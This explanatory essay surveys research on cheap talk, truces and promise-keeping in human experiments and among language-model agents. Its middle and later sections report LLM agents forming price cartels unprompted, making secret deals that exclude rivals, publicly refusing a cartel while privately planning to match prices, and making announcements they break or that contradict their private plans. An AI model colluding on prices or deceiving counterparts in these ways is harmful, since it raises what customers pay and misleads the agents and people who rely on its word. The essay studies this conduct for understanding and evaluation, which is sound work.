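Arechar and colleagues let players report a choice but not discuss a plan. Dvorak and Fehrler tested open chat with 458 participants in Konstanz. Some pairs could talk for two minutes before the first round, some could also talk for 40 seconds before each later round, and others couldn't talk at all. The players also differed in what they could see. Some learned their partner's real choices, some saw only the noisy results for both sides, and some saw only the result that affected them. Players in the last group were like a shop that knows its own sales but not its rivals' discounts.

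One chat was enough to start a truce. In the first round of the last three of the seven matches, more than 90% of players held back with chat, compared with fewer than half without it. Whether the truce lasted depended on what the players could see. Over eleven rounds with no further chat, restraint fell by 10 percentage points among players who saw real choices, 31 among those who saw noisy results for both sides, and 35 among those who saw only their own. When players could chat before every round, restraint didn't fall at all in the first group, and it fell by 8 points in the second and less than one in the third.

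Part of the reason is that players who talked were more forgiving. Among players who saw noisy results for both sides, those who had held back and then saw an apparent attack held back again 43% of the time without chat, 68% with one chat and 79% with chat before every round. Talk also helped players repair a truce. After a round in which they had attacked and their partner appeared to have attacked too, players went back to holding back 8% of the time without chat and 34% with repeated chat. Many players who saw only their own results truthfully told their partners what they had seen, which gave both sides a shared record.

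The published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), also concludes that one conversation is enough when players can see each other's choices, but that they need to keep talking when they can't. The statistical support is uneven. In the working paper, the extra benefit of repeated chat for average restraint did not differ significantly between clear and noisy conditions across all seven matches, although it did in the last one.

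The effects were much larger than those in Nottingham. A single chat raised average restraint by 53 points without noise in what players saw and by 39 to 44 points with it, compared with 11 points for Arechar and colleagues' messages in their more favourable game. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different payoffs and participants. But open chat lets players agree on a whole plan, including what to do after a bad result, and Cooper and Kühn also found more cooperation with chat than with fixed messages. For pricing agents, this suggests that a single email announcing a truce may be enough if prices are public, but not if rivals can offer secret discounts.

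### Steady moves by language models

An agent must also behave consistently enough for its rival to recognise a breach. If the agent alternates between restraint and attack for no reason, its rival can't tell a betrayal from the agent's normal behaviour, and the threat of retaliation loses its effect.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured this kind of instability in four small models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Copies of the same model played ten-round games in 19,200 pairs, without knowing how many rounds there would be. The games included a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The instructions presented each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or as international relations. In half the pairs, each model sent the other one sentence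 before every move.

The models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. They made it less steady in five, all with a social or team setting.

Two models that behaved very strangely account for much of the average. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Without messages, Qwen switched 94% of the time and Granite 92%, whereas an agent that chose at random would switch at most half the time. Both alternated even in a game where holding back gave a higher payoff whatever the other side did. In the games where Lorè and colleagues checked, most of the pairs that alternated perfectly did so in step, both holding back in one round and both attacking in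 the next, so this was neither turn-taking nor retaliation. The models may simply have tended not to repeat their last answer.

Some of the effect had little to do with what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text the model saw just before its move. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 points, while unrelated sentences about the sky and the grass lowered it by 7. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences worked about as well as the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect, so the steadier play in full games must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the history of play they had influenced.

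Steady play is also different from keeping promises. An agent that promises restraint in every round but always attacks never switches, yet its break rate is 100%. An agent that truthfully announces "I'll hold back today and undercut you tomorrow" may switch every round and have a break rate of zero. Lorè and colleagues' measure treats steady attackers and steady cooperators alike and doesn't compare their moves with their messages.

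In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of rounds in which both models held back rose from 42% without messages to 72% with them. The share in which one model held back while the other attacked fell from 33% to 20%. These results don't show that the models held back because they feared retaliation. One could test that by varying the chance of another round and checking whether the models held back more often when it was higher.

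*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same four models, argues that stability should come first: "Before agents can be aligned to be 'good,' they must first be reliable." This makes sense for truces, because a rival can respond sensibly even to a consistent attacker. But stability is only a starting point, and instability may not be a problem for much larger models.

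### Price-fixing and the people outside the truce

Companies that fix prices face the same problem as the players who saw only their own results. When a member's sales fall, it can't tell whether a rival has given secret discounts or customers are buying less. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a study of a sugar-refining cartel that met every week to adapt its agreement and work out whether anyone had cheated. Another study they cite examined a range of cartels and concluded that truthful sales reports were important to all of them. Members learn from talking whom to punish and when to forgive, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

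Selling agents propose such arrangements without being told to. In the auction where DeepSeek R1 asked its rivals to avoid undercutting, three sellers and three buyers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. According to *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, each agent was told to maximise its profit and given an optional chat channel, but the instructions never mentioned coordination. Several sellers proposed taking turns to make the best sale. Under such a rota, the other sellers can punish one that goes out of turn by denying it later turns. Claude Sonnet 4 told the others, "We've pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83," which, if accurate, meant buyers were paying $17 more per trade.

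OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the models tested, read the logs and scored them for evidence of illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. A seller could get a high score by proposing a price floor that the others ignored, so these figures don't measure how many truces held.

When the sellers couldn't write to one another, some instead made deals with buyers that excluded the other sellers. DeepSeek R1 told one buyer exactly what to bid so that the two could trade at $32 and "undercut others".

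According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 in Vending-Bench Arena for drinks that cost the models $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, Sol broke the agreement by charging $2.14.

The retaliation condition suggests that this truce could have held. Suppose three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, and everyone buys from the cheapest machine if the prices differ. A machine that charges a cent less goes from earning 65 cents on a third of the sales to earning 64 cents on all of them. If the other two then sell at cost permanently, keeping to the floor is worthwhile when δ is at least about 0.66. With two machines, the threshold is about 0.49, so truces get harder to keep as the number of sellers grows. Agents that could change their prices often during a simulated year would meet either threshold until shortly before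 the end, provided they expected their rivals to retaliate. Sol's breach illustrates that agents may not play an equilibrium in which the truce holds, even when one exists.

Anthropic's models have varied in how readily they collude, with no steady trend across releases. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena. Fable 5 was later the only model to start one in a game against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Opus 5 came next and colluded in every game, while Opus 5.5 after it never did. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 proposed price floors even after recognising that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law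 against it. It also suggested dividing the products between the machines, which would make cheating easier to spot because a rival would only have to check what was on sale.

In one run, Fable 5 refused in writing an invitation to join a cartel, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. If the competitors keep their prices high because they expect Fable 5 to match them, customers pay as much as they would under an agreement, although nobody has promised anything. Someone who checked the agents' emails only for agreements would miss this.

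Whether a truce is good therefore depends on whom the attack would have hurt. If two agents agree to stop hacking each other's computers, people who rely on those computers benefit too. If they agree to stop cutting prices, they avoid competition that would help their customers. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table is the same in both cases because it leaves out everyone except the two agents. Frequent talk, shared records and forgiveness after accidents would make either truce last longer, so a company that gives its agents these features also needs to restrict which truces they may join. For the same reason, a count of broken truces is a poor measure of the harm a model does. Sol's customers paid a cent less because Sol broke its word, and they would probably have saved more if Sol had never proposed the floor.

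## Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

Fear of retaliation can't protect a truce when the two sides will never meet again. In theory, talking beforehand shouldn't help either. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison, 2012) models players who can announce their moves for as long as they like before a single round. It proves that they can settle only on an equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both attack.

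People do much better than this. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, had Dutch participants play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Joint restraint paid each player €8 and joint attack €4, while a lone attacker got €12 and the victim nothing, so attacking paid €4 more whatever the other player did. Only 21% held back when they had to choose before meeting their partner, compared with 77% when the two could first talk face to face for two minutes.

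### How much talk helps, and which kind

Several meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, find that talk increases cooperation. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis covered 130 experiments from 37 studies, in which people cooperated 47.4% of the time on average. According to He and colleagues, Sally's work and a later review by Daniel Balliet found that meeting and talking raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average.

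Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. By a standard conversion, written messages would raise cooperation from 50% to about 70%, and face-to-face discussion would raise it to about 90%.

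*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), the newest and largest of these reviews, found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature it examined. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports an average effect of 0.46 for communication across 191 comparisons from 76 studies, not far below the 0.60 for letting players punish one another. But results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.69 to 1.62. Communication also helped more in games where the players' interests conflicted more, the opposite of what one would expect if it worked only by helping people coordinate.

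These averages include repeated games, where the threat of retaliation can also make a promise credible. They also combine very different kinds of message. According to *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009), Sally found that cooperation rose with spoken communication and with promises that experimenters had asked for, but not with written communication. In Bracht and Feltovich's own experiment, an investor could entrust money to a partner, who then either split the proceeds or kept everything. Partners could announce only "Split" or "Keep" on a computer, which had little effect. Showing investors what the partner had done last time worked much better.

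Emails between pricing agents fall somewhere between these cases. The agents can't see or hear each other, but they can write whatever they like. Bracht and Feltovich cite another experiment in which people contributed more to a common fund after unrestricted typed chat than after exchanging only numbers, and most after talking in person.

He and colleagues tried to separate the reasons talking in person works so well. In one version, partners looked at each other in silence for ten seconds, which barely changed their behaviour. In another, they talked for two minutes but could not say anything that would become a lie if they later attacked, which ruled out promises. In that version, 43% held back. Allowing promises raised the figure to 77%.

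A dislike of breaking promises may explain only part of the last 34 points, because a promise also helps the listener judge whether the speaker is cooperative, and many people are willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner. Using participants' predictions about each other, He and colleagues attribute 74% of the total increase to this kind of judgement and 26%, or about 15 points, to the promise's effect on the person who made it. Some of the first part of the increase may have another cause. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2015) argue in *I Cannot Cheat on You after We Talk* that discussing the game draws people's attention to a relevant social norm, and He and colleagues' participants could discuss fairness even when they couldn't make promises.

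### Keeping one's word, or not letting someone down

Two explanations for promise-keeping have received the most attention. One is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the listener expects. The other is that people feel guilty about giving someone less than that person expected. If guilt is the reason, a promise works by raising the listener's expectations, which the speaker then doesn't want to disappoint.

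Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, set out the guilt explanation and tested it with students in Santa Barbara. Player A could stay out, in which case both players got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six, an average of $10. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had rolled the die.

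Suppose B thinks that A expects a roll with probability τ. A then expects 10τ dollars on average, and gets nothing if B doesn't roll. Charness and Dufwenberg assume that B's guilt is this disappointment multiplied by a number γ, which measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B should roll if

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

When γ is 0.5, B rolls only if B thinks A is more than 80% confident that B will roll. A promise can raise τ above that threshold.

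Without messages, 44% of B players chose to roll. When B could first write A a note in B's own words, 67% did. In a second version, where staying out paid each player $7, the share rose from 25% without messages to 49% with them. Across both versions, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. People who already planned to roll may have been more willing to promise, so this gap could overstate the effect of promising.

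Even so, a player who trusted a promise could expect about $7.50 in the first version and $8.30 in the second, more than staying out paid in either. These promises were kept far more often than those on the handwritten slips in Charness's earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where only about one in ten held. It may have helped that, unlike in the earlier game, B wrote the note freely and B's choice counted only if A had trusted B, so B didn't have to worry about an attack from A.

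Notes from A to B, by contrast, did not make B more likely to roll. B rolled 39% of the time with them and 44% without. Notes helped only when B, the player who could cheat, made the promise.

Fear of what the experimenters might think doesn't seem to explain these results. The *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove the influence of outside observers. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

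Guilt is harder to establish. In every version, B players who rolled gave higher estimates of A's expectations than B players who didn't. But the decision to roll may have come first, because people who intend to roll may assume that others expect it. A promise also means both that B has given their word and that A expects more, and either could lead B to roll.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them. His 192 participants, students in Jena, chatted in pairs by computer, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. A random draw then gave one member of each pair the choice between keeping €14 and taking €10 while rolling a die for the other, with the same odds as before. In half the pairs, Vanberg replaced the chooser's partner with someone from another pair. The chooser knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner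 didn't know. New partners who had been promised a roll by someone else therefore expected about as much as partners who had been promised one by the chooser.

If guilt about expectations were the reason for keeping promises, choosers should have treated both partners alike. They didn't. The table shows how often they rolled:

| | Partner from the chat | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had not |
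|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooser had promised to roll** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| **Chooser had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

People behaved differently only when they faced the person they had made a promise to. Choosers knew that a new partner who had received someone else's promise had higher hopes, but they did not roll significantly more often for them.

Expectations differed slightly between the two cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosers who had promised estimated their original partner's confidence at 0.80 and the confidence of a new partner who had also received a promise at 0.76. The difference was not statistically significant. One of Vanberg's regressions links a full point on this scale to a rise of 43 percentage points in the rate of rolling, so a difference of 0.04 would account for about 2 of the 19 percentage points between the rates of 73% and 54%.

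Vanberg's result is strong evidence that a promise has an effect of its own, but it doesn't rule out guilt. Choosers who thought their partner expected more were more likely to roll, even after he accounted for promises. His game also differed from Charness and Dufwenberg's, in which B responds to someone who has chosen to take a risk. Vanberg's recipients had no decision to make, and disappointing them may not feel as bad as disappointing someone who has deliberately trusted you.

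### What breaking a promise has to cost

Suppose that breaking a promise costs the sender *k*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. In the running example, attacking earns A 1 + *p* more than holding back, where *p* is the probability that B holds back. A should therefore keep a promise of restraint if

*k* ≥ 1 + *p*.

To keep its word, A needs a *k* of at least 1 if it is certain that B will attack (*p* = 0), and at least 2 if it is certain that B will hold back (*p* = 1). An agent with a *k* above 2 keeps its word whatever it expects the other to do, and one with a *k* below 1 always breaks it.

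Between these values, an agent has more reason to cheat the more it trusts its partner to hold back. An agent with a *k* of 1.5, a moderate dislike of breaking promises, keeps its promise if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to hold back, and cheats if it thinks B is more likely to. If both agents have a *k* of 1.5, joint restraint isn't an equilibrium, because each would cheat if it were sure the other would hold back. In one equilibrium, each randomly holds back half the time. In the others, one agent keeps its word and can end up with nothing because the other exploits it.

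Guilt has the opposite effect, because it grows with the listener's trust. Suppose guilt reduces A's payoff from cheating by 3 times the probability that A thinks B assigns to A holding back. If the two agents trust each other equally, the condition becomes 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, so A should keep its promise when *p* is at least 1/2. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which reassurance helps. If B replied "I trust you completely", A would then be more likely to keep its word, whereas with a fixed *k* the same reply could make A more likely to cheat.

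Laboratory experiments provide little evidence of how large *k* is when the stakes are high. In the games run by He and colleagues, Charness and Dufwenberg, and Vanberg, cheating a cooperative partner earned 4 dollars or euros more than cooperating. If every payoff in the running example were a thousand times larger, *k* would have to be between 1,000 and 2,000 to have the same effect, and someone who gives up €4 to keep a promise might not give up €4,000.

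### Whether language models have a similar cost

People who keep a costly promise give up money they could have spent. A language model has no wages, and profit affects its choices only because somebody has told it to pursue it and training has made it follow such instructions. For a model, *k* is therefore how much of its assigned goal it will give up to do what it said it would. This definition doesn't require the model to feel anything. An experimenter could estimate *k* by holding the promise and the rival's behaviour fixed while raising the reward for cheating until the model cheats.

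One reason to expect a *k* above zero is that models learn from text written by people, most of whom approve of keeping promises. A price of $2 is therefore a natural continuation of "I promised to keep cola at $2". A model has no personal reputation, but the double-blind experiment suggests that people don't need one to keep their word, and a model could have learned the same habit.

Developers also try to train models to be honest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Anthropic wants Claude to bring the same core values to its dealings with other AI systems as with people, while allowing for the differences between them. The constitution also lists doing what you say you will do among the standards of a good professional. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company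 wants its models to behave, has a narrower main rule on honesty. In the 2025 editions, the rule is that a model should not, by default, mislead users or developers, and a rival company's pricing agent is neither.

But a rule against lying doesn't require an agent to keep its promises. An agent that sincerely promises on Monday to hold its price has not lied, even if it undercuts its rival on Tuesday. Honesty training applies most directly to the model call that writes the promise. The later call that sets the price doesn't assert anything to the rival, so the agent needs a separate disposition to keep promises made in earlier calls.

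That later call is somewhat like Vanberg's choosers after a switch. It can read the promise and see that the rival is relying on it, but it may or may not treat the promise as its own. "I promised to hold at $2" in the agent's notes might have more effect than "the pricing system agreed to hold at $2." Replacing the model during a truce creates the same problem, because the rival's expectations stay the same after the system that made the promise is gone. Experimenters could easily adapt Vanberg's design to test this by giving a model otherwise identical records that attribute a promise either to the model or to its predecessor, then comparing the prices it sets.

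A model may also treat the exchange as a game in which bluffing is acceptable. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that poker players don't feel guilty about deceiving each other, because nobody expects the truth. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution likewise cover sincere statements but not role-play that a user has set up. An agent whose instructions describe a competitive simulation could treat its truce offers as part of the game, while a rival's agent takes them literally.

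Models sometimes make promises they shouldn't. A well-trained model that has promised to fix prices might reasonably decide that the law and its customers' interests matter more than its word to a competitor. Its *k* would then be low for that promise but might still be high for a promise to stop attacking a rival's computers. So Opus 5's 11 broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena don't show that it would break a legitimate agreement as readily, but they do show that Anthropic's written standards were not enough to make its word reliable there.

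Even if some models have a high *k*, a rival may not be able to tell which ones. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could watch and question each other, and their predictions were better than chance, but an agent that receives an email may not know which model wrote it or what instructions that model has. A model with a *k* of zero can write the same promise as one with a *k* of 3. Companies also choose and instruct their models, so a company that profits from broken truces has a reason to choose an agent that breaks them.

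## How often language models do what they announced

An agent's emails don't show how much it would give up to keep its word, but experimenters can compare what a model announces with what it then does. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over six games, the models broke their word 56.6% of the time.

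Each game lasted one round and had three to five players:

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | Cheap or expensive dish | 5 for the cheap dish or 10 for the expensive one, minus an equal share of the bill (the dishes cost 2 and 8) |
| Bar | Go or stay home | 0 for staying; 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5 |
| Volunteer | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; 1 for not volunteering if somebody else does, otherwise −5 |
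| Fishing | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The fish caught, or nothing if the total exceeds three per player |
| Common pot | Put in 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pot |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0 to 5 | 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times one's own |

Only one player was a model, and the others were imaginary. The experimenters gave the model the rules, told it to maximise its payout, and listed what it and the others had announced. The model then chose a move and briefly explained it. The experimenters had picked all the announcements, including the model's own, which let them test every model on the same full set of situations. They asked about each situation five times and recorded the most common answer.

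### Who gains when a model breaks its word

Shi and colleagues sorted breaches into four kinds, based on whether the breach made the model better off and whether it left the group worse off. They judged both on the assumption that the other players would do as they had announced.

In one fishing game with three players, nobody gets any fish if the total catch exceeds nine. The model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each, so they all get nothing if everyone keeps their word. If the model catches one instead, the total stays within the limit and the model gets a fish, which is a "win-win" breach. If it catches none, the others get their fish but the model gets nothing, which is an "altruistic" breach. A breach is "selfish" if the model gains and the group loses, as when a diner announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one. It is "sabotaging" if it hurts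 the model and doesn't help the group, as when a player announces a trip to a quiet bar and then stays home.

The models were more willing to break their word when nobody would suffer. When a situation allowed a win-win breach, they took it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for selfish breaches, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones.

But the average for selfish breaches covers several games, of which the restaurant bill is closest to a truce because it is a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players. The published percentages imply that the nine models broke 83 of their 108 promises to order the cheap dish, or 77%. GPT-5, its two smaller versions, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B broke all of theirs. People can be just as unreliable. Charness's students broke about 90% of their handwritten promises of restraint in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

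The overall break rate hides large differences in how the models treated their fellow diners:

| Model | Announced cheap, ordered expensive | Announced expensive, ordered cheap | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 38% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 63% |

Llama departed from its announced choice more often than GPT-5 did, but its orders were much better for the other diners. It ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 cases, and GPT-5 never did.

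GPT-5's break rate of 50% is what a model would score if it ignored its announcement. GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time, and the experimenters had it announce that dish in half the cases. In a game with six possible moves, a model that ignored its announcement would match it one time in six, a break rate of 83%. Its average over all six games would be 66.7%, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini scored at every group size. The average for all nine models was 56.6%, only about ten points below the score for ignoring announcements.

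A few models did the opposite of what they had announced. In the bar game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed home whenever it had announced it would go, and went whenever it had announced it would stay home. This helped it in half the cases and hurt it in the other half.

### Breaches that the models didn't mention

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 breaches and rate how aware each model seemed to be that it was breaking its word. In 49.6% of cases, the explanation never mentioned the announcement. The figure was 19% for Qwen3-235B and 83% for GPT-5-mini. For example, when GPT-5-nano caught five fish after announcing it would catch one, it wrote only about how large a catch the lake could sustain. In another 4% of cases, the model mentioned its announcement but not that it was departing from it.

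Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches came from "unreflective payoff optimization" and not from deliberate deception. The models' explanations had to be brief, so some models may have considered the announcement without mentioning it. GPT-5-mini's behaviour is consistent with its explanations, however, because it broke its announcements as often as a model that ignored them would. By contrast, in about a third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's breaches and 40% of Qwen3-235B's, the explanation openly treated the announcement as something to break or to use strategically. Claude justified one breach by pointing out that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules."

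The main weakness of the study is that the models didn't choose their announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned announcement would probably break its own too. But participants in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises more often than they honoured other people's, and a model may also treat the two differently. Some assigned announcements were also ones no sensible player would make, such as a catch of two fish, which would have destroyed the lake. And since the other players were imaginary, nobody was relying on the model's word.

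### Announcements that the models chose

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a second study by the same researchers and a further colleague, removed this weakness. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that covered its intended move, what it would say in public and how it would react to the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent reread its plan and all the announcements, and chose its move. After seeing the results, it rated every other agent's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and carried these ratings into the next round.

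In groups made up of copies of one model, the break rates were:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Common pot | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently reliable or unreliable across the games. Claude's break rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Llama was the most reliable of the three models in the fishing game and the least reliable in every other game. A company could not have predicted an agent's break rate in one of these games from its rate in another.

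Incentives explain some of the variation. In the weakest-link game, as in a Stag Hunt, an agent has no reason to break a promise of full effort if it expects the others to keep theirs. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in this game and earned the maximum of 5 points every round. But GPT and Llama broke 15% and 25% of theirs, respectively, under the same incentives.

Across all the combinations of game and model in the table, about 79% of breaches followed an announcement that already differed from the agent's private plan. For GPT and Llama in the restaurant game, the figure was over 99%. The exception was GPT in the volunteer game, at 4.5%. There, GPT usually announced its actual plan, then changed the plan after receiving the others' messages. Such a change can be reasonable, since a group needs only one volunteer, but the break rate counts it the same as a planned lie.

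### How break rates changed over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns. Some groups broke their word at a high rate throughout, such as GPT in the restaurant game, at 90% or more in every round. Others soon became more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. Others improved more slowly. Llama's rate in the weakest-link game fell from 72% to 10% over the ten rounds, and Claude's in the fishing game fell from 95% to 41%. Only GPT in the volunteer game broke its word more often over time, rising from 10% in the first round to more than 30% from the fourth round on.

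Agents that became honest did not always become cooperative. In the restaurant game, Claude's agents mostly stopped breaking their word, but they did it by announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and they still earned 2 points. In the common-pot game, GPT's break rate fell from 97% to 1% by the ninth round. Its average payoff in that round was 5.00, so the agents were keeping all their tokens and announcing that they would. Claude's break rate in the same game fell from 100% to 8%, but its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so by the last round each agent was putting in about two of its five tokens. A listener could have relied on both models' announcements by then, but only Claude's agents had reached anything like a truce.

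In the first study's terms, an agent in the volunteer game commits a win-win breach if it drops out when another agent has announced that it will volunteer, because the other agent still prevents the loss. But in the first round of the second study, 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, none did, and every one of them lost 5 points. A breach that would be harmless if everyone else kept their word can cause large losses when several agents reason the same way, as copies of one model are especially likely to do.

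### Splitting a restaurant bill five ways

The restaurant game is the clearest example of why a high break rate need not mean that any player is exploiting another. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets a meal worth 5 to them and pays 2, for a payoff of 3. If all five order the expensive dish, each gets a meal worth 10 to them and pays 8, for a payoff of 2.

Suppose one of five diners switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one. It values the expensive dish at 5 more than the cheap one. The switch adds 6 to the bill, and the diner pays a fifth of that, or 1.20. It is therefore 3.80 better off, and each of the other four is 1.20 worse off. If the other four all stay with the cheap dish, the switcher gets 6.80 and they get 1.80 each.

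GPT's and Llama's agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate in this game, 96.7% and 98.4%. GPT's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99, close to the maximum possible when everyone orders the same dish. Each breach by a GPT agent left every other diner 1.20 worse off than if the agent had ordered what it announced, while each breach by a Llama agent left them 1.20 better off.

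It isn't clear why Llama kept making threats that it didn't carry out. Its agents gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07, where 1 meant "will definitely defect/lie", although nearly all of them had held back in every round. Like the break rate, this scale doesn't distinguish an agent that says false things from one that does harm.

For a truce, a more useful measure would be how often an agent attacked after promising to hold back. That rate would be close to 100% for GPT in the restaurant game. Llama hardly ever promised restraint, so it would have almost no promises to count. One could also weight each breach by how much it harmed the other side, so that a price one cent below an agreed floor would count for less than a price war.

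### Groups that mixed models

Llama's habit worked well in groups made up only of Llama agents but badly in groups with other models. Shi and colleagues grouped one Llama agent with four GPT agents or four Claude agents. When Llama announced first, it averaged 0.82 points a round with GPT, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With Claude, it averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. When Llama announced last and could read all the other announcements first, its average fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude.

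Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models read announcements. They say Llama takes "I'll order the cheap dish" as a commitment and adjusts its own order to match, whereas GPT and Claude treat such statements as talk that may or may not mean anything. This would be a serious problem for truces between agents from different developers. Two agents can agree on what "cola at $2 tomorrow" means but disagree about whether it is binding, in which case only the agent that thinks it is will hold back.

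The published results only partly support this explanation. A lone Llama agent gets 2.00 when everyone orders the expensive dish and −1.80 when it alone orders the cheap one. Its averages therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so Llama may well have relied on some false promises. But the Claude agents broke only 14% of theirs. They nearly always ordered the expensive dish and usually announced it, yet Llama did worse with them than with GPT, so misplaced trust can't explain much of its loss with Claude. Llama seems to have kept doing what it did with its own copies, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

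The gap could also reverse. Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT agents, while two grouped with three Claude agents earned 2.70 points less than the Claude agents.

A gap in payoffs does not always mean that one agent exploited the others. Shi and colleagues write that the gaps in the bar game were below 0.40, but their full results list gaps of up to 8.51, for a Claude agent among four Llama agents. When Llama agents played the bar game among themselves, they nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home. A Claude agent that joined such a group could go to an almost empty bar and earn 10 points, while the Llama agents got 0, as they would have without it.

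Claude and GPT did equally well in the restaurant game because they all ordered the expensive dish. According to Shi and colleagues, about 90% of the announcements in the first round were false promises to order the cheap one. By the fourth round both models were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, although nobody was better off. This shift to truthful announcements can't have happened in every arrangement, because when a single Claude agent spoke first among four GPT agents, Claude still broke 44% of its announcements over the ten rounds and GPT broke 66%.

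Llama earned 2.99 points a round in groups made up only of its own copies and almost nothing among Claude agents, so a developer who had tested it only against copies of itself would not have predicted its losses. A company whose pricing agent will meet rivals from other developers needs to test it against those developers' models too.

### Training an agent to make money

Both studies used general-purpose models to play a game. A company might go further and train its agent on the profits the agent makes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how such training affects honesty.

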